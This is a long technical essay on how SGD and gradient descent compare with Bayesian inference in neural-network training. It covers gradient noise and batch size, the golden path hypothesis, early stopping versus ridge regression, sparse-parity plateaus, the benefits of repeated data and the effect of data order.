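The group compared loss after equal numbers of steps because it wanted to know how gradient noise affects where training ends up, rather than how much computation it saves. In offline training, large batches were ahead at first but levelled off at a higher loss than small ones, while in online training they stayed ahead throughout. Small batches still have a practical advantage because each step uses fewer examples. When the group plotted the CIFAR-5m runs against examples seen, larger batches did worse. The ImageNet comparison is the weakest of the three because its "online" runs went over the images ten times, with random crops and flips to vary them.

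The online result has two possible explanations. Low noise might lead training to a different and better region that noisy runs never reach, which Vyas and colleagues call a fork in the road. Or noisy and low-noise runs might follow the same path, with the noisy ones fluctuating around it at a somewhat higher loss. Under this second explanation, which they call the golden path hypothesis, SGD on fresh data is a noisy version of exact gradient descent on the population loss.

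To decide between them, the group changed the batch size partway through training. One GPT-2-small run used batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 steps, 60% of its training, and then switched to 512. Its loss dropped sharply, then followed the curve of a model trained with batches of 512 from the start, shifted along the time axis. Another run switched from 512 to 64 after 960 steps. Its loss rose at once, then followed a shifted version of the small-batch curve. If there had been a fork in the road, the first run would have stayed on its own, worse trajectory after the switch.

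Two models can have the same loss and make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared predictions directly. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token, the total variation distance is

$$TV(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The group averaged it over 32,000 test sequences, comparing models at equal loss. Soon after the switch from 64 to 512, the distance between the switched model and a model trained at 512 throughout was almost the same as the distance between two models trained at 512 from different random seeds. A model that stayed at 64 was further from the model trained at 512. The result was the same on CIFAR-5m, including when all the runs started from identical weights.

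A random seed is a demanding baseline in one sense, since developers usually treat the choice of seed as unimportant. But the test averages over ordinary inputs, so the result would hardly have changed if early noise had altered the models' behaviour on one prompt in a million.

### The quadratic case

Vyas and colleagues prove the hypothesis for a bowl-shaped loss, $L(w)=\tfrac12 w^\top Hw$, where the matrix $H$ describes how steep the bowl is in each direction. (Their version omits the factor of one half, which makes no real difference.) The gradient is $Hw$. If each step adds random noise $\xi_t$ with mean zero, SGD with learning rate $\eta_t$ gives

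$$w_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH)\,w_t-\eta_t\,\xi_t$$

Averaging both sides removes the noise and leaves the rule for exact gradient descent, so the average position of the noisy runs matches the noiseless path at every step. The expected loss exceeds the noiseless loss by an amount proportional to the variance of the noise.

The proof works because the gradient of a quadratic is linear in the weights, so the average gradient equals the gradient at the average position. This equality fails on other loss surfaces. If runs start on a ridge between two valleys, for example, noise determines which valley each one enters, and the average of their positions may lie on the ridge, where none of them is. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that simple examples contradict the hypothesis, and offer it only for "natural settings". They also don't claim that the weights themselves stay close, because reordering a network's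 units doesn't change what it computes.

Other simple models behave similarly. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) studies learning from sampled tokens instead of the full distribution of possible continuations. In linear models, the average training path matches the noiseless path except for higher-order corrections in the learning rate, and sampling adds fluctuations whose variance levels off. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that noise carries information about when a network is about to learn a new feature, but that the network learns the same features in the same order without noise. The paper leaves open when the golden path hypothesis holds more generally.

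### Weight decay still helps

Regularisation can still help in a single pass, even though there is no gap between training and test loss and so no overfitting to correct. Vyas and colleagues consider the possibility that only the data and the architecture matter in this setting, and they give a counterexample. On CIFAR-5m, with fresh data, a small amount of weight decay (shrinking every weight slightly at each step) gave a lower test loss than none.

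Weight decay can be read as a Bayesian prior that favours small weights, but then the penalty, measured against the average loss, should shrink as $1/N$ with the number of examples $N$. Developers don't usually shrink it this way. In the two 2026 studies discussed below, by Cattaneo and Shigida and by Zhou and colleagues, the decay setting was 0.1 both for a run of 25 billion tokens and for runs of more than 375 billion. When weight decay helps on fresh data, it probably does so by changing how training proceeds. Its effect shows that choices outside the likelihood can affect the result even when SGD noise doesn't.

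### Tests on larger models

GPT-2-small is tiny by current standards. The closest thing to a batch-switch experiment on larger models is in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, where Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) used the open models OLMo 1B and 7B. They continued training from a series of saved checkpoints for 2 billion tokens at different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that didn't raise the loss by more than 0.01. This critical batch size was near zero at the start, grew quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. Below it, batch size makes little difference to loss per token, as expected if noise only jostles the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches are more than five times that size, so its gradients are probably even less noisy.

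They then trained OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens under three schedules, and on another 50 billion while the learning rate fell to zero. The growing schedule started at 1,024 documents per batch and doubled the batch size twice. The task column gives the loss on correct answers to benchmark questions, in bits per byte. Lower is better throughout.

| Batch size | Steps saved | Loss before learning-rate decay | Loss after decay | Task loss before decay | Task loss after decay |
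|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 documents | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 1.0112 | 0.9999 |
| Growing from 1,024 to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 1.0316 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 documents | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 1.0571 | 1.0193 |

The best and worst losses are 0.017 apart before the decay and 0.007 apart after it. The golden path hypothesis predicts this, because lowering the learning rate removes most of the jitter. The task results fit the hypothesis less well. Before the decay, the small-batch run had the highest loss of the three but the lowest task loss, and it was still best on the tasks at the end. Merrill and colleagues consider the growing schedule broadly competitive and caution that such effects are hard to measure precisely. The table can't show that noise caused the difference, because each schedule was run only once and the learning rate rose along with the batch size. It does show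 that runs with nearly equal average loss can still rank consistently on a narrower set of texts.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a formula for the loss curve. Their models are small, with 10 to 80 million weights, but the test is quantitative. They approximate the expected loss as

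$$L(\tau)\approx F(\tau)+\tfrac14\,\eta(\tau)\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the sum of the learning rates so far, $F$ is the loss that noiseless training would reach, and $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma$ is the total variance of the gradient noise. The derivation starts from a quadratic loss. Using a run with a constant learning rate as reference, they predicted the curves of transformers trained on generated images under other schedules. A single fitted constant of 0.21, close to the theoretical 0.25, worked across schedules, model sizes and lengths of training. On this account, much of the familiar drop in loss at the end of training comes from the weights settling down rather than from new learning.

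The noise term also explains why developers might enlarge their batches as training proceeds. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 122 million to 1 billion weights at a constant learning rate, with batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. Small batches needed less data to reach high target losses, while large batches needed less to reach low ones. Each target loss also had a minimum batch size, below which training couldn't reach it. On a larger mixture-of-experts model, increasing the batch from 2 to 6 million tokens gave a lower training loss than holding it at 4 million.

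Gradient noise isn't constant, though the quadratic theorem assumes it is. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) moved the weights of untrained OLMo2 models in random directions and measured the noise at each distance. Its variance grew roughly in proportion to the distance for a model with 100 million weights, and to the distance to the power 1.49 for one with a billion. For plain SGD on a quadratic loss, the average path would still match the noiseless one, since that part of the proof only needs the noise to have mean zero. In training, scaling the batch size with distance gave a lower validation loss than fixed small or large batches did for the same number of tokens.

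These results all concern loss, mostly average loss. They support the hypothesis that noise is harmful in a single pass and should be minimised. None of them repeats the comparison of predictions in a model with a billion weights.

### When noise changes the path

Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, found an effect of noise that doesn't average out. Optimisers with momentum combine the current gradient with earlier ones, using a parameter $\beta$ that controls how slowly old gradients fade. For SGD with momentum and batch size $b$, they show that training approximately descends a modified loss, averaged over possible orders of the data:

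$$L+\frac{\eta\beta}{2(1-\beta)^2}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2+\frac{\eta\beta}{2(1-\beta)(1+\beta)}\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma}{b}$$

The last term penalises regions where the gradients of individual examples differ widely. It vanishes for very large batches, so batch size slightly but systematically influences where training goes. Adam has a more complicated correction that can push towards sharper or flatter regions, depending on its settings and the batch size.

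Cattaneo and Shigida checked the prediction on a Llama-3 model with 280 million weights, trained on about 25 billion tokens with no repeated batches. Raising one of Adam's momentum settings had opposite effects on the final model's sharpness for small and large batches. Sharpness is how much the loss can rise when every weight moves by a small amount. They cite findings that it affects how much a model forgets in later training and how well it works after its weights are rounded. Two runs could therefore have the same loss and predictions throughout training and still respond differently to fine-tuning, a possibility Vyas and colleagues didn't test.

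Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a more drastic failure in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*. They prove that SGD on fresh data can get stuck where noiseless training succeeds. Their network has two units, each active on half of the inputs. The first task aligns the units, and the second requires them to separate. Only inputs that activate exactly one unit push them apart. If the angle between the units is $\delta$, these inputs make up a fraction $\delta/\pi$ of the total, and weight decay shrinks $\delta$ exponentially during the first task. Every other input moves both units together, while weight decay brings them closer still.

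The population gradient includes the rare inputs at their correct weight, so noiseless training recovers. After 400 units of time on the first task, it needs about 34 on the second. In simulations with batches of 16, four SGD runs never drew a separating input and stayed stuck. Their gradients were unbiased throughout, as Aitchison's argument requires, but an average over all possible batches can depend on batches that hardly ever occur.

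For any fixed length of pretraining, small enough steps restore the agreement, and nobody has shown that language models get trapped like this. The mechanism still matters for rare behaviour. A situation that arises on one token in $10^{15}$ contributes to the population loss, but a run of 33 trillion tokens has only about a 3% chance of sampling it. Descent on the population loss poorly describes a real run when the useful gradient comes mostly from such tokens.

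### Where the randomness comes from

In some accounts, SGD acts as a Bayesian sampler because its noise makes the weights wander until the time they spend in each region matches that region's posterior probability. A single pass does not explore in this way if the noise only perturbs a path that the starting weights and the data already determine. The size of the perturbation is also wrong for a posterior, because it depends on the learning rate and the batch size, whereas a posterior narrows as the number of examples grows.

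The total variation test is weaker evidence for a fixed path than it first appears. If each run were an independent draw from one distribution over functions, a run that switched to low noise would typically differ from a low-noise run by as much as two low-noise runs differ from each other, which is what Vyas and colleagues observed. Their result indicates that early noise doesn't alter the distribution of final functions, at least on ordinary inputs. If the path is also nearly deterministic, runs that share their starting weights should end up much closer together than runs that don't.

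In the posterior picture of Mingard and colleagues, random starting weights can supply the randomness for sampling, so the noise isn't needed for that. But the share of starting points that lead to each function must match that function's posterior probability. Aitchison's argument doesn't imply such a match in pretraining, because an unbiased gradient depends on the loss around the current weights and not on how much of the weight space computes each function.

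## What is learned before training stops

For linear regression, one can calculate both the Bayesian posterior and the weights at any point in gradient descent, and so see exactly how stopping early differs from conditioning on the data.

### Ridge regression and gradient flow

Suppose a training set contains $n$ examples, each a list of input numbers $x$ with a response $y$. The response is a weighted sum of the inputs, $\beta\cdot x$, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the learner must estimate the weights $\beta$. Half the average squared error, plotted against the weights, forms a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The curvature $c$ in each direction is the mean square of the inputs along that direction, so the bowl is shallow in directions where the inputs hardly vary.

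The simplest Bayesian prior over $\beta$ is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same variance $v$ in every direction. The posterior mean is then the ridge regression estimate, which minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda$ times the squared length of $\beta$, with $\lambda=\sigma^2/(nv)$. In a direction with curvature $c$, the ridge estimate is a fraction $c/(c+\lambda)$ of the weight that fits the training data best.

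Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If it starts from zero, the gap to the best-fitting weight shrinks at rate $c$, so after time $t$ it has learned a fraction $1-e^{-ct}$. Time here means the sum of the learning rates. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared the two methods by setting $\lambda=1/t$. At $t=1000$, the fractions are:

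| Curvature $c$ | Ridge regression, $c/(c+1/t)$ | Gradient flow, $1-e^{-ct}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.99995 |
| 0.0001 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

Both methods learn the steep direction almost completely and the shallow one hardly at all. They differ in the intermediate direction, where ridge regression still misses 9% of the signal and gradient flow misses 0.005%. No choice of $\lambda$ removes the difference in every direction, but the difference has a limited effect on accuracy. Ali and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of gradient flow's weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, whatever the true weights are and whenever training stops. The factor is at most 1.22 if the true weights have no preferred direction and one chooses the best $t$ and $\lambda$. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the two methods' lowest errors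 differed by 0.4%.

So stopping early has much the same effect here as an explicit prior, though ridge regression keeps a small advantage on problems that fit its prior. *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) shows that on such problems, except in trivial cases, plain gradient descent never quite matches ridge regression with the best $\lambda$, even when stopped at the best step. With the right ridge penalty added to the loss, the error falls with every step, so there is no reason to stop early.

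### The prior that would match gradient flow

One can also work out which prior would make a Bayesian agree with gradient flow exactly. Let the prior variance $v(c)$ differ between directions. The Bayesian then learns a fraction $c/(c+\sigma^2/(n\,v(c)))$ of the signal, and setting this equal to $1-e^{-ct}$ gives

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,v(c)}=\frac{c}{1-e^{-ct}}-c=\frac{c}{e^{ct}-1}$$

$$v(c)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{e^{ct}-1}{c}$$

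Ali and colleagues point out that, with this prior, gradient flow stopped at time $t$ is exactly the Bayes estimator. At $t=1000$, the prior's variance in units of $\sigma^2/n$ is about 1,050 in a direction with curvature 0.0001, 2.2 million for curvature 0.01 and $2\times10^{434}$ for curvature 1. The ridge prior has a variance of 1,000 in every direction.

This is not a prior in the usual sense, because it depends on the curvatures of the training set, so nobody could write it down before seeing the data. Statisticians sometimes let a prior depend on the inputs, but this one also depends on when training stops, which is a worse problem. If a developer trains for another hour on the same data, the prior changes although no new evidence has arrived. The match also covers only the posterior mean, not the uncertainty around it.

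Single-epoch training makes the implied prior somewhat less strange. In one pass with a constant learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $b$, training time is proportional to the number of examples, so $t=\eta n/b$. In shallow directions, where $ct$ is small, the implied variance is close to $\sigma^2t/n$, which equals $\sigma^2\eta/b$. This stays constant as more examples arrive, as a prior's variance should. In steep directions, the variance still grows exponentially with the length of training. Developers also lower the learning rate and often enlarge the batches during a run, which changes the variance in shallow directions too.

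Gradient noise doesn't improve the match. On quadratic losses it only adds to the error when batches are fresh, and Paquette, Paquette and colleagues prove in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* that the same is true in high dimensions when SGD repeats its data.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a method on this dependence on time in *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference*. They treat training as a sequence of statistical models with random weights, one for each moment, and use the training data to choose when to stop. Their rule was competitive on protein measurements from UK Biobank and reduced the need for held-out data. The rule is principled, but it uses the data to choose the "prior". The method applies to neural networks only when training leaves their internal features essentially unchanged.

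Others reject the Bayesian reading outside linear regression. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) discusses a method meant to give a network a Bayesian prior through its starting weights, with hypotheses near those weights treated as more probable. It argues that the supporting theory assumes linear regression with a Gaussian prior, and that the induced prior need not be the intended one. It also questions whether training for a fixed number of epochs can balance fit to the data against distance from the starting weights. This last objection is weak for a quadratic loss, since every stopping time corresponds to some such balance. But language-model developers also fix their training budgets in advance, and no formula like the one above exists for their networks.

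### Where ridge regression and a single pass fall behind

Ridge regression looks good in these comparisons partly because several of them assume true weights with no preferred direction. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It considers problems where the linear model is correct and the signal isn't overwhelmingly larger than the noise. It compares the methods by excess error, the error on new examples beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. For every such problem, some stopping time gives gradient descent an excess error at most a constant factor larger than ridge regression's. But on some of these problems, even with the best $\lambda$, ridge regression's excess error is larger than gradient descent's by a factor that grows as a power of $n$.

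For example, suppose the $i$th steepest direction has curvature $i^{-2}$ and the true weights are concentrated in the steepest directions. In one case of this kind, the worst-case excess error of gradient descent falls as $n^{-0.89}$, while that of ridge regression falls no faster than $n^{-0.8}$. Ignoring constant factors, that is a 12-fold difference at a trillion examples. The middle row of the table shows the cause, which is that ridge regression has a 9% shortfall while gradient flow has almost none. Ridge regression can reduce its shortfall only by lowering $\lambda$, which lets in more noise from the shallow directions.

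Ridge regression is Bayesian inference with one particular prior, so outperforming it is not the same as outperforming Bayesian inference in general. That prior is wrong in these problems because it puts as much expected signal in shallow directions as in steep ones. If the prior matches the distribution the true weights are drawn from, no method can achieve a lower expected error from the same data than Bayesian inference. Wu and colleagues show that early-stopped gradient descent is more robust than Bayesian inference with an equal-variance prior, in that it works well over a wider range of problems.

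Full gradient descent can reuse the same $n$ examples any number of times, but language-model developers don't train this way. Wu and colleagues therefore also analysed single-pass SGD, and found that neither method is always better. A single pass limits training time, so SGD learns little in directions with curvature below roughly $\log(n)/n$, even if the data contain enough information to estimate the weights there. If the $i$-th largest curvature falls as $i^{-3}$ and enough of the signal lies in low-curvature directions, the excess error falls only as $n^{-0.5}$ for a single pass, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $n^{-0.6}$ for repeated passes.

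In their example of the opposite, one direction holds all the signal, and at least $n^2$ other directions contain only faint random variation. Repeated passes let gradient descent fit individual examples through those other directions, which leaves part of the signal unlearned. In a single pass, fitting one example this way barely affects the next, so the errors keep moving the weights toward the signal. The excess error of a single pass then falls almost as fast as $1/n$, while gradient descent's can't fall faster than $n^{-0.2}$. This gap is mainly theoretical, because single-pass SGD's progress in the signal direction depends on $n^{0.1}/\log n$, which is still below one at a trillion examples. When the curvatures decay quickly and smoothly, as in any power law steeper than $1/i$, full gradient descent's excess error is at most a constant factor larger than a single pass's.

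Part of this carries over to other losses. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, show that for any smooth convex loss, $T$ steps of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ come close to minimising the loss plus a ridge penalty of about $1/(\eta T)$, within constant factors. Wu and colleagues cite a related result that the weights from gradient descent and from ridge-penalised minimisation never point more than 45 degrees apart. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) proves that early-stopped gradient descent can classify points from Gaussian clusters at the best possible rate when the curvatures decay quickly. The theorem establishes that a good stopping time exists, but computing the one it uses requires knowing the true distribution.

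### Rare words as shallow directions

Text also has shallow directions, and rare words are the simplest example. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) studies a linear model that predicts each token from the one before it. With squared error, each token is a separate direction, and its curvature equals the token's frequency. Under Zipf's law, the $k$th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. By the time gradient flow has learned 63% of what follows the 1,000th most common token, it has learned only 1% of what follows the 100,000th.

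This delay comes from gradient descent, which needs more steps as the vocabulary grows, not from a lack of data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a corpus as long as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run, even the rarest token would appear about 27 million times, so simple counting would show very accurately which tokens tend to follow it.

Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount regardless of gradient size. It does better than gradient descent when the vocabulary is large and its frequencies follow Zipf's law, but worse when frequencies fall off more steeply. The choice of optimiser therefore affects which facts a model has learned when training stops, even with the same data, architecture and starting weights.

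### A function that gradients are slow to find

In these linear models, training always makes steady progress in every direction. In other problems, a few examples are enough to identify the right function, but gradient descent makes no visible progress for a long time.

The standard example is sparse parity. Each input is a string of random bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of the bits at $k$ hidden positions. With 50 bits and 4 hidden positions, there are $\binom{50}{4}=230{,}300$ possible sets of positions. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so about 18 noiseless labels can be enough in principle. With 28 labels, the chance that any wrong set remains is below 0.1%. A computer can check all the sets in a moment, and a Bayesian who began with equal belief in each would now be nearly certain of the answer.

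A partly correct guess doesn't help gradient descent. The product of three correct positions and one wrong one agrees with the true label exactly half the time, just like any other wrong guess. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) cites a lower bound under which gradient descent with a constant level of noise needs at least $n^{\Omega(k)}$ computational steps on any architecture, where $n$ is now the number of bits. The number of steps therefore grows at least as fast as a power of $n$ whose exponent increases with $k$. For $n = 50$ and $k = 4$, $n^k$ is 6.25 million.

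The group trained 15 kinds of small network on fresh examples, with 10 to 30 bits, 2 to 4 hidden positions and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. Every combination had a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps. The error typically stayed near chance for most of the run and then dropped abruptly.

Barak and colleagues give good evidence that this is not a blind search that eventually gets lucky, though it looks like one. In a million runs, none succeeded much earlier than usual. A run's length depended mainly on its starting weights and very little on which examples it drew, which fits the golden path hypothesis of Vyas and colleagues.

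The networks were making gradual progress that didn't show in the loss. For example, a single unit with equal weights is active when most of the bits are $+1$. The gradient for the weight at a hidden position measures the correlation between the unit's activity and the product of the other three hidden bits, while the gradient at any other position measures the correlation with a product of five bits. A majority vote correlates slightly more strongly with products of three bits than with products of five, so the hidden positions receive slightly larger gradients. The difference is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, or about 1/350 here. Detecting it through the sampling noise takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples, or 125,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

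The Bayesian in this comparison had an advantage because the prior covered only parities. In the posterior picture the prior comes from random weights, and random networks almost never compute a parity. Barak and colleagues put the probability that one even correlates with a sparse parity at $2^{-\Omega(n)}$. Still, a low prior would delay a Bayesian only briefly. If the parity started 500 bits behind, and rival functions did no better than chance on new labels, about 500 examples would close the gap. After 5,000 examples the posterior would favour the parity by about 4,500 bits, while a network that had trained on each example once would probably still perform at chance. $P_B$ and $P_{SGD}$ would then differ almost completely in the probability they assign to the parity, and the loss depends heavily on whether the parity is learned.

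Stopping early also has a different effect here than in linear regression, where ending a run 10% sooner slightly reduces accuracy in the shallow directions. For a simplified network, Barak and colleagues prove that gradient flow has an error of at least 49% for nearly all of its training time, then quickly learns the whole function. A run that ends 10% too soon may therefore have learned nothing useful, and no penalty on the size of the weights has the same effect.

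### Using the same examples again

In a single pass, each training step uses new examples, so training that needs many thousands of steps also needs many thousands of examples, even when 28 are enough to determine the answer. When Barak and colleagues repeated a small training set and added weight decay, their networks learned parities from far fewer than $n^k$ examples. The networks first memorised the training set and only later began to get new examples right, a delay called grokking.

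Repeating data can do more than add training steps. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani et al., 2024) shows that a second step on the same batch can reveal a feature that a step on a fresh batch would not. In one of the paper's examples, each input has $d$ random components, and the label is $y=z^3-3z$, where $z$ is the input's component along one hidden direction. The first gradient step can't find this direction because that would require $y$ to correlate with $z$, and the average of $yz$ is zero. SGD that uses each example once then needs on the order of $d^2$ steps to find it.

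When gradient descent reuses a batch, the first step has already moved the weights slightly along each training input, by an amount that depended on its label. The network's response to that input now depends partly on the label, so the next gradient depends on higher powers of $y$ too. Although $yz$ averages to zero, $y^3z$ averages to 324, which moves the weights along the hidden direction. With 5,000 components and batches of 15,000 examples, the network started learning the direction after two steps on one batch, but learned nothing after two steps on fresh batches of the same size.

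*From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that the benefit of reusing a batch depends on the learning rate, and that reuse is no better than ordinary one-pass SGD if the steps are too small. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) points out that one-pass SGD can get the same benefit from a modified loss function. The explanation fails on harder targets, where proving that reuse helps requires following training over many passes.

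This mechanism can't help with some targets, such as parities. A parity's labels are $+1$ or $-1$, so every power of a label is either 1 or the label itself and adds no information. Dandi and colleagues show that the smooth equivalent, $z_1z_2z_3$, also has directions that remain hard to learn. Repetition still speeds up learning of parities, and *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) attributes this to the sampling biases of small datasets. One of its training schedules starts with 100 passes over a thousandth of the data a single-pass run would use, and finishes with 4 passes over a tenth of that data.

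Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers with 35 million weights to multiply two numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after dividing the product by 67. All the models below trained on 600 million examples, in about 9.4 million updates, and differed only in how many of the examples were distinct.

| Distinct examples | Average uses of each | Average accuracy | Models that reached 99% |
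|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| 600 million | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The models trained on fresh examples always answered 0, which scores 3%. When Charton and Kempe extended some runs to 2 billion examples, five of 19 models with 100 million distinct examples learned the task, but none with fresh examples did. The repeated examples can be chosen at random. Accuracy reached 92% when 25 million examples chosen this way appeared 18 times each, mixed with 150 million that appeared once. Repetition also helped models learn greatest common divisors. Models given a billion fresh examples could recognise 27 of the divisors up to 100, while models given 25 million examples about 42 times each could recognise 62.

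An ideal Bayesian would do at least as well, on average, with 600 million distinct examples as with 25 million, and would learn nothing from seeing a noiseless example again. The networks instead did better with fewer examples repeated more often, and those given the most distinct examples learned nothing. Other runs show that the same architecture can compute the right function, which fits every example. The prior can't explain the difference, since it was the same in every run. The models are small and the tasks artificial, and the results don't establish whether repetition helps in pretraining, where it takes the place of other text. But they show that a trained network can fail to learn a function that would dominate its posterior.

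### How far language resembles a parity

Some text follows rules much like a parity. For example, the last digit of a 13-digit ISBN is a check digit. To calculate it, one multiplies the first 12 digits alternately by 1 and 3, adds the results, and takes the digit that brings the total to a multiple of ten. A model that ignores one of the 12 digits will predict the check digit barely better than chance. Yet each ISBN in the training data provides up to 3.3 bits of evidence for the full rule, so a million of them would outweigh any plausible prior against such a short calculation.

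Most of language is easier to learn gradually. A rough grasp of grammar or of a document's topic reduces the loss immediately, and one skill often makes the next easier to learn. Text also contains worked steps. If a document included the running product of the four hidden bits, the problem would split into three multiplications of two numbers, and the first would involve only 1,225 possible pairs of bits. Barak and colleagues leave open how many parity-like searches real tasks such as language and programming contain.

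Single-epoch training on text also involves more repetition than the theory assumes. Dandi and colleagues prove their results for independent random inputs, but they note that real datasets contain many nearly identical examples, so they expect even a single pass to behave like training that reuses examples. This seems reasonable for common phrases and widely copied documents, but less reasonable for a rule that appears in a few unrelated places.

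Learning where to attend gives a more realistic example of a long plateau. In the main task of *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025), the answer depends on one token in a sequence of $T$, where each token is a vector of $d$ numbers. The model has to learn which token matters and how to transform it, and slow progress on either one delays the other. The model learns the transformation slowly at first because it spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token makes up only $1/T$ of what it processes. Until the transformation is partly right, the gradient does not favor attending to one token over another.

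In their simplest model, the plateau lasts for a time roughly proportional to $T\sqrt d$. Small transformers trained with Adam made the same sudden transition, after a plateau that grew roughly as $T^{0.8}d^{1.29}$. Replacing Adam with plain SGD made the plateau much longer. The group found similar behaviour when transformers learned to recall associations from earlier in a sequence. The transformers do this by forming an induction head, a mechanism that large language models also use to continue patterns in their input.

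Repetition shortened the plateau in these experiments too. In the simplest model, if the relevant token appears $B$ times in the sequence, the plateau is about $B$ times shorter. With $d=64$, if the same token fills the relevant position in half of all sequences, the formula gives a plateau about a quarter as long, even for the loss on sequences without that token. The advantage is temporary because the uneven data slow later learning, and more realistic networks can overfit to the repeated token. Ordinary text contains both kinds of repetition, since names recur within a document and common facts recur across documents.

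The overall loss curve can therefore be smooth despite many separate plateaus, including some that outlast the training run. A million ISBNs in a corpus of 33 trillion tokens affect the average loss by at most $10^{-7}$ bits per token, so a model could finish training still guessing the last digit, and the curve would not show it.

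## The order of the data

Whether a model retains something that appears only a few times in its training text may depend on when it appears. For a Bayesian, it makes no difference. The posterior after each document serves as the prior for the next, so for a hypothesis $h$ and documents $d_1,\dots,d_n$

$$P(h\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)\;\propto\;P(h)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(d_i\mid h)$$

and reordering the documents only reorders the factors.

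The formula assumes that the documents are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that under any one hypothesis, reading one document doesn't change the probability of another. A language model with fixed weights meets this condition if it processes each document separately, because only the weights connect one document to the next. A Bayesian who reads the whole web and then all the mathematics reaches the same posterior as one who alternates between them, so the data don't have to be shuffled.

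### An exact learner that needs one pass

For linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the Kalman filter processes each example once and ends with exactly the Bayesian posterior. In the simplest case, it estimates a single number from measurements $y_t$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Its posterior after $t$ measurements has mean $m_t$ and variance $v_t$, which it updates by

$$\frac1{v_t}=\frac1{v_{t-1}}+\frac1{\sigma^2},\qquad m_t=m_{t-1}+\frac{v_t}{\sigma^2}\,(y_t-m_{t-1})$$

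The second equation has the form of a gradient step with learning rate $v_t/\sigma^2$, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the prior has the same weight as one measurement, the rate at the $t$-th measurement is $1/(t+1)$. Starting from a mean of 0, a measurement of 6 moves the estimate halfway, to 3, and a second measurement of 3 leaves it there. In the opposite order, the estimate moves to 1.5 and then a third of the way from 1.5 to 6, which also gives 3. With a constant rate of one half, the two orders would give 3 and 3.75.

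With many weights, $v_t$ becomes a covariance matrix. For a billion weights, that matrix has $10^{18}$ entries, so nobody trains language models this way. But the filter is closely related to natural gradient descent, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher matrix measures how strongly small changes to the weights affect the model's predictions. *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (Ollivier, 2017) proves that the online natural gradient with learning rate $1/(t+1)$ is identical, at every step, to a Kalman filter estimating the weights. The result covers neural networks that output probabilities for a set of categories, such as tokens.

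For networks, the equivalence is with the extended Kalman filter, which linearizes the model around the current estimate. That estimate depends on the examples seen so far, so the order of the data can matter again.

Ollivier also worked out that a constant learning rate $\eta$ corresponds to a filter with a fading memory, which multiplies the log-likelihood of all earlier observations by $1-\eta$ at every step. This would be sensible for a learner who believed that the true weights were drifting, since old evidence would then be out of date, but if the weights are fixed it discards valid evidence. Ollivier notes that the $1/t$ rate is often too slow in practice, especially far from the optimum, which is a good reason to accept some forgetting.

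### How fast an example fades

Ordinary SGD doesn't adjust its steps with a covariance matrix. On a quadratic loss with curvature $c$, each step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the effect of every earlier example on the parameters by $1-\eta c$. After $k$ steps, a fraction $(1-\eta c)^k$ of that effect remains. With $\eta c=0.01$, 0.7% remains after 500 steps.

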